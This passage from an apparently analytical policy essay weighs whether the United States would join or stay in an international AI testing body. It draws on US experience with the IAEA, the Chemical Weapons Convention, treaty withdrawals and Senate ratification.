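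The list omits the IAEA and the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban, although both send inspectors to American sites. Many of the listed bodies only study, advise or hold meetings, so weak powers alone would not protect an AI body from US withdrawal. The administration seems more likely to stay in bodies that let it check on rivals, though the subject matters too, since many of the listed bodies work on climate or development. The list even includes a body made up of friendly countries, the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats in Helsinki, which helps EU and NATO countries deal with threats such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

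Some departures are easier to reverse than others. The United States joined the Paris Agreement under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again in January 2026. It could join and leave so quickly because no president asked the Senate for a vote. Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* argues that a future president could also rejoin the 1992 UN climate convention without a new vote, because the Senate's original consent still stands. If that is right, supporters of an AI treaty would need 67 Senate votes only once, even if one president withdrew and a later one wanted to rejoin.

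### Could an AI body copy the successes?

The IAEA and the Chemical Weapons Convention both monitored activities that the United States wanted other countries to limit, and neither took away anything the United States was determined to keep. A body that tested whether AI models help with biological weapons would meet these conditions, because no American company wants to sell such help, but a body that slowed AI development would not meet them under an administration that wants to win the AI race.

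In both cases, an American agency also acted as an intermediary between foreign inspectors and American companies. CAISSI would need new legal powers to fill that role. Congress could instead give the role to the new regulator proposed in one of the three frontier bills.

The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly because the treaty restricted trade in some chemicals with countries that stayed out. Like chemical companies then, American AI companies have large foreign markets to lose. OpenAI and Anthropic already want international standards, and less keen companies might change their minds if members of an AI body bought models only from countries that had joined.

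Clinton's willingness to bargain is harder to copy. He accepted 28 conditions because he wanted the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Trump has shown no such interest in a global AI body. A later president who wanted one would also face a delay. The convention took effect more than four years after the United States signed it, so joint testing would have to begin under a non-binding arrangement while the Senate considered the treaty.
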